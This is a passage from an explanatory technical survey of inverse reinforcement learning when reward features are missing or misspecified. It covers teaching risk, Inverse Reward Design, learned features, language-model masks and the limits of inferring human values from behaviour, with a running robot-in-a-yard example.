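where D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The number σ is the least by which A stretches any vector at right angles to the ones it hides, and it equals 1 if A only drops features. More demonstrations reduce ε, but they have no effect on ρ · D.

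The second term can be much larger than the actual loss. Suppose a robot that cannot detect mud must choose between the straight path and the detour. In the owner's units, ρ · D is 1.05, although the two paths differ by only 0.38. If the owner always takes the detour, the robot can match the owner's grass total only by doing the same, so it loses nothing.

In a worse case, the learner can do as badly as possible. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner sees only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes to the right end and alternates between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step in the long run. The learner can't distinguish this policy from one that does the same at the left end, which averages −0.75. The teaching risk is 1, the highest possible value.

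When the learner is missing features, an imperfect demonstration is sometimes safer than a perfect one. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner may confuse this only with alternating between the middle cell and the one to its left. The learner then earns either 0.25 or −0.25 per step.

In experiments on grids with 100 features, learners with random incomplete views of the features often performed well despite a fairly high teaching risk, and their results varied less as the risk fell. Haug and colleagues say their bound is generally too conservative. A high risk also did less harm with a discount factor of 0.9 than with 0.5. Haug and colleagues explain that a patient learner needs to know of only one rewarding place, even if it is far away, whereas an impatient learner has to recognise the rewards nearby.

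Computing the teaching risk requires the true weights, so a learner cannot use it to detect a missing feature. A teacher who knows the weights can use it to decide which feature to add first.

### A missing feature that coincides with a listed one

While the flower bed was wet, the three features seemed to be enough. "In mud" and "on a flower bed" had the same value on every square, so the list could express the owner's reward exactly, with a representation error of zero. A penalty of 0.5 for mud and none for flowers predicts the same crossings as a penalty of 0.5 for flowers and none for mud. A million recordings from the wet yard would not distinguish the two, though the robot would meet every performance guarantee there. A few crossings with a dry bed, or with mud elsewhere, would be more useful.

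Designers who write a reward by hand have the same problem, since they test it only in situations they have thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, just as IRL treats behaviour. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to encounter only grass, dirt and a target, and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while keeping off the grass. When the robot comes to lava, it drives through because the reward does not penalise lava.

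Their remedy starts from the assumption that the written reward produces good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. The probability of the true weights w, given the written weights w̃, is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · e^(β w · φ̃)/Z(w),

where P(w) is the robot's prior belief and φ̃ is the average of the feature totals that the written reward produces in the training environment. The factor Z(w) stops weights from seeming likely merely because they make every behaviour look good, and β expresses how competent the designer is. In one version, the calculation is the same as maximum-entropy IRL with β imaginary demonstrations, all from the training environment. That environment contains no lava, so even a very large β gives the robot no information about the weight on lava.

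The robot therefore has to plan cautiously. It samples plausible weights, scores each step at its lowest value under any of them, and chooses the path with the highest total. The scores need a reference point, because otherwise the choice would depend on where each feature's scale has its zero. In initial tests, the best reference point was the average of the features in the training environment.

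Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In one version, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava, whereas the cautious robot preferred a target on which both sensors agreed.

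In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per square. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because lava produced unfamiliar measurements and the plausible rewards assigned them different values. When the designer instead trained a classifier to label the terrain and attached rewards to its labels, every method did worse. The classifier had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava square as a target.

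A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer in such cases. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes a reasonable approximation of the true one. In the dry yard, the three listed features give the flower bed a reward of 0 whatever the weights are, so uncertainty about the weights cannot make the robot avoid the flowers. With "on a flower bed" as a fourth feature, the robot would consider a penalty of 0.5 possible and take the detour. It would also avoid ordinary mud, even though the owner doesn't mind it.

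### Detecting that no listed feature fits

A learner can also check whether its features explain the demonstrations at all. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by adding a scaling factor β to the maximum-entropy model, so that a person's trajectory x has probability proportional to

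e^(−β θ · Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) is the vector of feature totals and θ contains the weights, here treated as costs. If β is 0, the person moves at random, and a large β means that the person nearly always picks the cheapest trajectory. IRL methods usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ, and keep the length of θ at 1 because doubling θ would otherwise have the same effect as doubling β. If β comes out low for every θ, the person's behaviour looks random whatever the weights are, which suggests that the list is missing something.

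Twelve people guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. For each task, the robot estimated the features' weights and its confidence β from single demonstrations and from all 12 together.

| What people tried to do | On the robot's list? | Single demonstrations | All 12 together |
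|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of the 12 | Right weights, fairly high confidence |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in all weights | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from a different position | No | Some gave high confidence that the laptop mattered | Low confidence, leaning towards the laptop |
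| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear | Right weights, reasonably high confidence |

The third row shows the flower bed problem with real people. From the new position, some paths that kept the coffee away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop. The wrong feature explained those paths well, so they gave the robot no evidence that a feature was missing. Other people took a path close to the laptop, and their demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. More demonstrations helped here only because people took different paths.

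The last row shows the opposite error. The optimal path under the table feature lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise even though the robot had the right feature. Low confidence can therefore also mean that the designer defined a feature differently from how people think about it.

In a second study, people corrected the robot during the task by pushing its arm. The robot estimated β from how efficient each push was. If a much smaller push could have produced the same change in the listed features, the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot then adjusted its weights less when its features seemed less likely to explain the push.

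Twelve new participants compared this with a robot that learned from every push. In the two of four tasks where the robot lacked the feature people were trying to correct, estimating β brought its final behaviour significantly closer to what they had been told to teach (p = 0.001). When the robot had the right feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β, but their ratings of whether it completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This is unsurprising, because ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot the missing feature.

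The robot with the flower bed would have passed this check while the bed stayed wet, because "in mud" explains every detour. Once the bed is dry, a single detour might only suggest that the owner likes grass. But if other crossings show that the owner keeps walks on grass short, no weights on the three features explain both the detour and the short walks, and the estimated β falls.

### The cost of irrelevant features

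The obvious precaution is to include every feature that might matter, but this can require more demonstrations. How many more depends on the goal. If the robot only has to perform as well as the expert, going from six features to 64 multiplies Abbeel and Ng's bound by about 15, but Syed and Schapire's by only 1.4. If the weights themselves have to be accurate, the lower bound by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rises about elevenfold, in proportion to the number of features. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, too, the learner needed fewer demonstrations without the irrelevant regions.

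A robot can also use irrelevant features to explain a demonstration wrongly. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people teach a robot its missing features directly. The paper gives the example of a person who moves a cup around a laptop. From that one demonstration, a robot might conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths.

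If irrelevant features vary independently, the learner can rule out each one quickly. Suppose each demonstration is a choice between two paths, and an irrelevant feature favours the chosen path half the time. The chance that it fits all n independent choices is 1/2^n. With 64 such features, 11 choices give at least a 95 per cent chance of ruling out every one as the sole explanation, and with 6,400 features, 17 choices do. No number of choices can rule out a feature that always coincides with the true reason, as mud did with flowers.

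Weighted sums of features are much harder to rule out. Each choice gives one inequality on the weights. If the differences in feature totals between chosen and rejected paths are linearly independent, some set of weights over d features will satisfy any d of these inequalities, whatever the person's real reasons. Bobu and colleagues warn of this effect, noting that a richer set of possible objectives makes it easier to mistake a missing feature for slight noise. With three features, a fourth choice can reveal that something is missing. With 64, a designer has covered more of what the person might care about, but the first 64 linearly independent choices will always fit some set of weights.

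## Learning the features instead of writing them

A designer can let the learner build its own features instead of writing a longer list of them. Demonstrations alone are not enough, because many possible features would fit them. The learner also needs other knowledge, such as a stock of simple components or extra help from a person. This knowledge has to narrow the search more when there are fewer demonstrations.

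### Combining simple components

Listing simple facts about a situation is often easier than saying which combinations of them matter. Suppose a driver goes fast except near police cars. "Going fast" and "near a police car" are easy to write down, but no weighted sum of them describes this driver, because a reward for speed also applies next to a police car, and a penalty for being near one applies at any speed. The reward needs a third feature, "going fast near a police car", which is the conjunction of the first two and is true only when both are true.

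Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a program build the conjunctions. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this method, FIRL, as a loop of two steps:

1. Find a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal, staying as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
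2. Use a regression tree to add distinctions where the current features are too coarse. The tree sorts states by questions about their components, so each of its end points is a conjunction, such as "fast: yes; police car near: yes". These become the features for the next round.

In principle, searching for conjunctions need not take many more demonstrations. Suppose a state consists of 20 yes-or-no components. For each component, a conjunction can require it to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, conjunctions. The numbers in the table come from the earlier formula n ≥ ln(M/δ)/ε, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ten possible values for each weight.

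| What the learner knows about the reward | Sufficient demonstrations |
|---|---|
| It is a weighted sum of three known conjunctions | about 100 |
| It is a weighted sum of three unknown conjunctions | about 740 |
| Nothing, so each of the 2^20 states has its own reward | about 24 million |

Most of the reduction in demonstrations comes from the reward being simple in terms of the components, even if nobody knows which combinations matter. The main difficulty is then computational, because there are about 7 × 10^27 ways to choose three conjunctions. FIRL avoids trying them all by building conjunctions gradually, but it can miss the right ones.

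Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. The table gives the results for a "lawful" expert, who drove fast but not in the right lane. The boosted margin method also builds features by training classifiers to tell the expert's path from the best path under the current reward.

| Method | Moves predicted wrongly | Distance from the expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
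|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Boosted margin method, given a relevant speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Boosted margin method | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random baseline | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

FIRL mispredicted nearly as many moves as the margin methods, but its feature totals were much closer to the expert's. The last four rows all show average speeds just over 1. Levine and colleagues attribute the boosted method's failure to the irrelevant features. When they started the boosted method from a single speed feature they knew to be relevant, it matched the expert's average speed but sometimes sped in the right lane.

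People still have to supply the components, and FIRL needs a model of the environment. Bobu and colleagues add that FIRL does not suit continuous states. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also start from predefined components and use Bayesian inference to search for conjunctions of them. They report accurate predictions of taxi drivers' behaviour from GPS data.

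### Assuming that similar states have similar rewards

A reward can also depend on features in ways that conjunctions describe badly, for example by fading gradually with distance. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replace the weighted sum with an assumption of smoothness. Before seeing any demonstrations, the learner expects the rewards of two states with features x and x′ to vary together by the amount

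k(x, x′) = b · exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

where b sets the overall scale and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. Suppose "in mud" has a relevance of 4 in the yard and the other features have a relevance of 0. All muddy squares then have the same reward, however else they differ, while the correlation between the rewards of a muddy square and a grass square is only e^(−2), or 0.14.

The learner estimates the relevances and the rewards together, searching for values that make the expert's moves probable under the maximum-entropy model and keep the reward simple. A penalty of Σ ln(λᵢ + 1) pushes the relevance of unneeded features towards zero. This lets a designer supply many features without leaving the learner free to use them all.

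Levine and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 32 by 32 squares scattered with coloured objects. A square had a positive reward if it was near objects of two particular colours, a negative reward if it was near only the first, and zero otherwise. With two colours, the learner had 128 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the nearest object of some colour was within a given distance. Sixteen demonstrations of eight steps were enough to find rewards that performed as well as the true one, although they covered at most 128 of the 1,024 squares. With 32 demonstrations, performance held up as the number of colours rose to 12 and the number of features to 768.

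FIRL also improved with more demonstrations in this test but always did worse. Levine and colleagues think this is probably because the demonstrations contained mistakes, which FIRL treats as optimal choices. A method that can build new features can also build them to explain errors, and FIRL built an overly complicated reward that made the mistakes optimal.

In a driving simulator, the Gaussian process did only slightly better than earlier methods on the training roads, at least with yes-or-no features. It did much better on new roads, which suggests that it had found the right features. Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tests that are hard for weighted sums. They expect maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as the Gaussian process when a designer already has features whose weighted sum gives the reward. The savings also depend on giving the learner distances to objects already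 separated by colour.

### Choosing a form for the policy

Metelli and colleagues developed a method that requires a family of policies with adjustable parameters but no reward features. It first fits a policy from this family to the expert's behavior. If this policy is optimal, a tiny change in any parameter leaves the expected total reward almost unchanged, as the ground is level at the top of a hill. Each parameter therefore gives a linear equation that the reward must satisfy. Solving these equations yields a set of features whose weighted sums include every reward that satisfies them.

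The equations usually have far too many solutions. A reward for each square and action in the yard has 400 unknowns, and a policy with ten parameters gives at most ten useful equations. Even the most flexible policy gives only 300, which leaves 100 unknowns undetermined, the same number as in Cao and colleagues' theorem. Metelli and colleagues choose a reward under which the expert's total reward falls steeply when the policy's parameters change. This rule selects one reward but adds no information about what the expert wants.

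Metelli and colleagues used 100 demonstrations in a simulated taxi task and 20 in each of two control problems. In the taxi task, a new policy learned faster from the recovered reward than from the true one. A reward can speed up learning by giving immediate feedback on each move, even if it isn't the reward the expert was following. The recovered reward covers only the states and actions in the demonstrations. Metelli and colleagues suggest a large penalty everywhere else, which in the yard would keep the robot off the 86 squares the owner never used, even if the owner had no objection to them.

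The hand-written knowledge is now in the policy. In the taxi task, the policy family depended on the taxi's location, the passenger's location, the destination and whether the passenger was on board. The clone cannot respond to anything the designer leaves out of that list.

### Learning from raw measurements

Deep IRL replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced a maximum-entropy version in 2015, and Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced Guided Cost Learning in 2016. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) tested a version in which each update raises the reward of the demonstrated trajectories and lowers the reward of trajectories that are nearly optimal under the current reward. The learner therefore has to keep planning during training.

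A neural network can learn a reward directly from measurements such as the positions of a robot's joints. But it has to find the features and learn how to combine them at the same time, and Bobu and colleagues argue that this takes a very large and varied set of demonstrations. The network they tested took 27 measurements as input and had two layers of 128 units, or about 20,000 parameters. Ten demonstrations of average length contained only about 610 states. A network that fits those states can still give the wrong reward elsewhere, for instance because it relies on a joint position that happened to change whenever the hand moved away from a laptop.

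### Teaching one feature at a time

Bobu and colleagues' alternative, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), asks a person to teach the missing feature directly. When someone corrects the robot and the listed features cannot explain the correction, the robot asks for feature traces. A feature trace is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along which the feature φ never increases:

φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i < j.

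By default, the feature should be close to 1 at the start of a trace and close to 0 at the end. To teach a robot arm about closeness to a laptop, a person places the arm's hand above the laptop and then moves it away until the distance seems safe. A few traces in different directions show the robot how the feature varies around the laptop. If a trace cannot run from 1 to 0, the person can rate the feature's value at each end.

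The robot trains a small neural network to reproduce this order. It models the chance that state s has more of the feature than state s′ as

e^(φ(s)) / (e^(φ(s)) + e^(φ(s′))),

so an occasional step in the wrong direction does not contradict the model. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one of the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410. Another 90 pairs tell the network that all the starting states should have about the same value, and likewise all the end states. The pairs from one trace overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 7,500 independent comparisons would.

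The robot then adds the network to its list of features with a weight of zero and uses the original correction to adjust that weight. Any method that learns weights from corrections or demonstrations can make this adjustment, since the feature is now available.

Bobu and colleagues give several reasons why traces could teach more than demonstrations. Traces pass through states that a good demonstration avoids, such as the space directly above the laptop. Traces also show how individual states compare, while a demonstration gives information only about the total reward of a trajectory. Finally, a demonstration has to teach both what matters and how much it matters at the same time.

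An expert first taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely matched the true values across 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. The network learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalised collisions with two objects and, less strongly, passing between them.

When the network received both positions and orientations from the raw state, it picked up false correlations between them, so Bobu and colleagues trained each network on positions alone or orientations alone. Choosing between the two requires knowing what kind of feature the person is going to teach.

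They then compared FERL with deep IRL in three tasks. In each, the robot started with two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. Both methods could use the two existing features. FERL received one to ten traces plus corrections from an expert, and deep IRL received one to ten demonstrations, which the researchers chose to be as informative as possible.

FERL's reward was closer to the true one than deep IRL's at every amount of data tested. FERL's error fell steadily as the number of traces rose, while deep IRL's showed no such trend. Given ten traces, FERL also produced better movements than deep IRL did with ten demonstrations, averaged over 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. Bobu and colleagues note that deep IRL might catch up with more data, but the test stopped at ten demonstrations, so it doesn't show how many deep IRL would need.

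Teaching features through traces still takes human effort. Ten traces contained about 390 states on average, compared with 610 for ten demonstrations, so they reduced recorded movement by only about a third. The larger gain was in accuracy. Each new feature also needs its own traces, while a demonstration can show several preferences at once.

In a study, 12 users each gave ten traces per feature by moving a simulated arm with a cursor. The features learned from these traces were much closer in quality to the experts' features than to random ones. The difference between users and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with so few people a real difference could easily go undetected. When Bobu and colleagues combined the users' features with expert corrections, the resulting rewards were still more accurate than those deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real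 arm.

All 12 users had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. In a home, the owner would first have to work out which features the robot was missing. Bobu and colleagues expect people to struggle with abstract features such as comfort, and with sudden limits, where there is no gradual change to demonstrate. In their 2022 extension, people taught every feature from scratch before demonstrating how to combine them. FERL beat deep IRL most of the time, but Bobu and colleagues describe the results as less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

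Traces do not automatically separate features that always occur together. If the yard's owner leads the robot out of the wet flower bed and onto the grass, the robot leaves both the flowers and the mud, so the network could learn either feature.

### Assuming few changes or few features

A designer who can't name the features may still know that there are few of them. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply this kind of assumption to rewards that change during an episode, such as those of an animal that explores, then looks for water and finally goes home. They assume either that the reward changes only a few times or that it is always a weighted sum of the same few unknown features.

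For rewards that seldom change, their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It extends each stretch for as long as one constant reward can explain it, then starts a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. The proof assumes a maximum-entropy expert, known transition probabilities and an exactly known policy.

The test used a grid of 25 squares with five actions, 50 steps per episode and five changes of reward. The table gives averages over ten random rewards. An agreement score of 1 means the algorithm placed every change correctly, and random guessing would score about 0.

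| Recorded trajectories | Changes found | Agreement with the true timing |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The learner needs so many trajectories because it has to estimate the probability of every action in every square at every step, 6,250 probabilities in all. Suppose the expert's visits are evenly spread and an action has a probability of 0.2. With 200,000 trajectories, Shehab and colleagues' formula allows an error of about 0.14 in the logarithm of that probability, which could hide some of the changes in reward, since some were no larger than 0.1. With eight million trajectories, the allowed error is 0.02. A preference for few changes helps the learner choose among the rewards that fit a policy, but it does little to reduce the data needed to estimate the policy.

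The rewards can be written as a table with one column for each time step, holding the rewards of all 125 combinations of square and action. If every column is a weighted sum of the same K features, the table has rank at most K, so a learner that assumes few features looks for a low-rank table that explains the policy. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm, which is easier and tends to produce a low-rank table.

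With two features, the table has 346 independent numbers instead of 6,250. If a designer supplied the two features, only 100 weights would be left to learn, one for each feature at each time step. In the test, the true features marked a home square and a water square, and the method recovered both. The recovered features are never unique, because sums and differences of the two features describe the same rewards, so Shehab and colleagues had to align them with the true features before comparing them.

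The recovered reward also transferred to two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that trap the agent. It produced behaviour closer to the true reward's there than an earlier method for rewards that change, and it also did better than a maximum-entropy method that had the true features but assumed a constant reward. All the methods in this test learned from the expert's exact policy, so the test doesn't measure how many demonstrations they need.

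Assuming few features does not help when the reward stays the same over time. All the columns of the table are then identical, so the table has rank 1 whatever the reward is, and the assumption rules nothing out. A list of features can still rule out rewards in this case. The yard's owner wants the same thing at every step, so low rank could not replace "in mud" and "on grass".

### Asking a language model what matters

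People can often say in a few words what a demonstration leaves unclear. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to turn an instruction into a list of the measurements that matter. In the paper, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The state is 19 numbers that describe the positions and rotations of the robot's hand and the things around it.

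Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. For this instruction, a correct mask keeps only the positions of the hand and the laptop. The robot still has to learn from the demonstrations how the reward depends on those positions.

The reward comes from a neural network that receives both the state and the instruction. During training, the program adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measures how much the network's reward changes. The training objective is

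maximum-entropy loss + λ · (total change in reward caused by the noise),

where λ sets the strength of the second term. The network thus learns to ignore the irrelevant numbers. Simply replacing them with zero would discard useful information whenever the language model wrongly marked something as irrelevant. With the noise penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still overrule a wrong mark.

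Belomestny and colleagues' convergence rate roughly illustrates why removing irrelevant measurements could help. If rewards vary smoothly over 19 dimensions, with β = 1 in their formula, halving the squared error takes about 1,400 times as much data. With six dimensions, for two positions of three coordinates each, it takes 16 times as much. That rate describes the worst case for a different method, so it does not predict how much less data a robot arm would need.

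Hwang and colleagues report a much smaller saving. Masked IRL used up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that learn rewards from language and demonstrations, and performed up to 15 per cent better. At best, it would need about 21 demonstrations where those methods needed 100. Those methods already receive instructions, so the comparison does not measure the saving over demonstrations alone.

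The simulated tests defined a person's preferences by five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. A person could want more of a feature, want less of it or not care, which gives 242 preferences, excluding indifference to all five. One network learns to handle all of them, so demonstrations of one preference can help with another. The learner never receives the five features, but the state already lists the objects they refer to. A robot with only a camera would first need another system to find the laptop and measure its position.

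An instruction such as "Stay away" can also be unclear because it doesn't name an object. GPT-5 then compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm took a detour around the laptop, the model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". If the detour avoided several objects, the program keeps every plausible reading as a separate training example.

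A clear instruction can also separate features that coincide in every demonstration, as mud and flowers did while the bed was wet. "Keep off the flowers" shows which one the owner cares about, as long as the robot's state records where the flowers are. But the owner has to know to say it, and the language model has to connect "flowers" to the right measurement. The model learns to do this by pretraining on large amounts of text, which a count of demonstrations leaves out.

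## Whether assumptions can be avoided when the goal is to learn human values

Some researchers hope to use IRL to give powerful AI systems a reward function that captures what people value in general. In a post on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans name Stuart Russell, who posed the IRL problem with Ng, as the best-known advocate of this idea. They think the idea is promising overall but expect several problems that more data would not fix.

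### Why a list for one task does not carry over

A short list of features reduces the number of demonstrations needed only if some weighted sum of those features comes close to the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's 15 highway features were adequate for lane choice and collisions, but none of them records whether a passenger urgently needs a hospital. A list for human values would have to cover every situation in which people care about something. Bobu and colleagues think it is impossible to specify all the relevant features in advance even for real-world robot tasks. If they are right, we can't infer how much data human values would take from the two-minute recordings that were enough on the highway.

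This argument rules out a hand-written list of features, but a learner could still learn its features from many people's behaviour and then fit each person's weights. *Data for IRL*, a post summarising a summer research project, supports this by pointing out that people share many values. Nearly everyone objects to hurting others unnecessarily, so a learner need not infer this again for each person.

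The earlier formula n ≥ ln(M/δ)/ε gives a rough estimate of how many demonstrations this saves. Suppose 50 learned features describe everyone's values, each weight has ten possible values, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Fitting one person's weights from scratch then takes about 1,180 demonstrations. If other people's data have already determined 45 of the weights, fitting the remaining five takes about 145. But the calculation assumes that everyone acts on their values perfectly. If most people put off unpleasant tasks, pooling their data would make procrastination look like a shared value.

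*Data for IRL* derives the kinds of data a learner would need from four properties of human values.

| Property | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Values depend on context | Behaviour from many different contexts |
| Values change over time | A continuing supply of new data |
| Values differ between people and groups | Data from many kinds of people |
| People do not always act on their values | More data, longer recordings and a better model of how people decide |

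Longer recordings help when something temporarily changes how a person acts. If someone becomes aggressive after taking a drug, a recording that starts after the drug takes effect makes aggression look like one of the person's values. The post does not estimate how much of each kind of data would be enough, and its author describes these conclusions as armchair reasoning.

Records of human behaviour are plentiful, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that much of the data is the wrong kind. Internet companies mostly have short snapshots of many people, while a long-term plan shows up only in a long record of one person. Even a long record may cover only what happens online, so it could show a student reading course notes every day but not the exam or job the reading was for. Videos cover more of life, but someone has to decide what counts as an action. If a pilot who is attacked hits back by reflex,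 labelling the blow as a choice builds in an assumption about how behaviour relates to values.

### The same behaviour from opposite values

Even with unlimited data and perfect predictions of what a person would do in any situation, a learner cannot work out what the person wants without an assumption about how well the person pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

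They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair fits the person if p(R) is the policy the person follows. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that makes the pair fit, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.

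Suppose the owner of the yard always takes the detour. With the original weights of −0.1 for grass, −0.5 for mud and −0.4 for a person, the detour earns −1.12 and the straight path −1.50. Reversing the sign of every weight changes these totals to 1.12 and 1.50. The table shows four pairs that all fit the owner's behavior.

| Planner | Reward | Why the owner takes the detour | What a robot would do to maximise this reward |
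|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: picks the highest total | Original weights | −1.12 is the highest total | Take the detour |
| Perverse: picks the lowest total | Opposite weights | 1.12 is the lowest total | Stay beside the neighbour forever |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | This planner always produces the detour | Anything, because all policies tie |
| Short-sighted: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the owner would make, 0 for any other | Each move along the detour earns 1 | Copy the owner, mistakes included |

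A robot that relied on the second row would get the owner a total of −5, the worst possible for a crossing that starts at the west gate.

Watching the owner in other yards would not show which explanation is right. Varied environments reduce the ambiguity between rewards when the expert is optimal, but here the two explanations predict the same behavior in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann define the perverse version of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so −p applied to −R gives p(R) in any environment. If the mud moves to another row, the perfect owner and the perverse owner both walk around it.

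### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent and short-sighted pairs come close to this minimum, because a program can build them from the policy with a few extra instructions. The perverse pair is about as simple as the perfect one, because they differ only by two changes of sign.

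The proof assumes a programming language in which these extra instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a specially designed language, the program for the true pair could be the single character "0", but designing that language would require knowing the true pair. Small differences in length can also matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit. If the changes of sign took ten bits, the perverse pair would be about a thousand times less likely. But how many bits they take depends on the language, not on anything the owner did.

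Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the pair of planner and reward people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pairs. They argue mainly that a reasonable planner has to include the exact size of each human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of the opposite reward remains.

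They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational. Observation cannot supply these. Even a weak assumption can help. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out a perverse owner. But it does not rule out the short-sighted pair, in which everything the owner does, including every mistake, is what the owner wanted.

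Knowing how a person reaches a decision could also help to infer their values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her decision procedure would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, but only to someone who already knew what each part of the procedure represented.

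### When the model of the person is wrong

Most IRL methods avoid this problem by assuming that people are optimal apart from random noise. Skalse and Abate point out that the relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model in common use. Steinhardt and Evans show that this mismatch can lead a learner to infer the wrong preferences. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes they knew may infer that they just wanted a walk.

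In another example, Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Steinhardt and Evans calculated what two models would infer about how much she values finishing it. One assumed that she was optimal apart from noise. As data from the first six days of waiting accumulated, this model wrongly became very confident that she valued finishing less than the effort it would take. When she finally did the work, its estimate only returned to roughly where it had started, because it now treated her choices as mostly random. The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs too much weight, and never became confident that she didn't care.

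Accurate predictions do not guarantee that the inferred values are right. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could do better, but a few small errors about the plan would make it score worse than the first model. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that the details of how someone works might reveal the goal, but they doubt that this would always be enough, because simple models of language have often predicted the next word better than models based on grammar.

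They also describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment for addiction existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, so even unlimited data would not lead a standard learner to reject it. People who know about addiction may still conclude that he doesn't value smoking. One proposal is to rely on choices people make after long reflection or expert advice, but this is also a normative assumption, though a plausible one.

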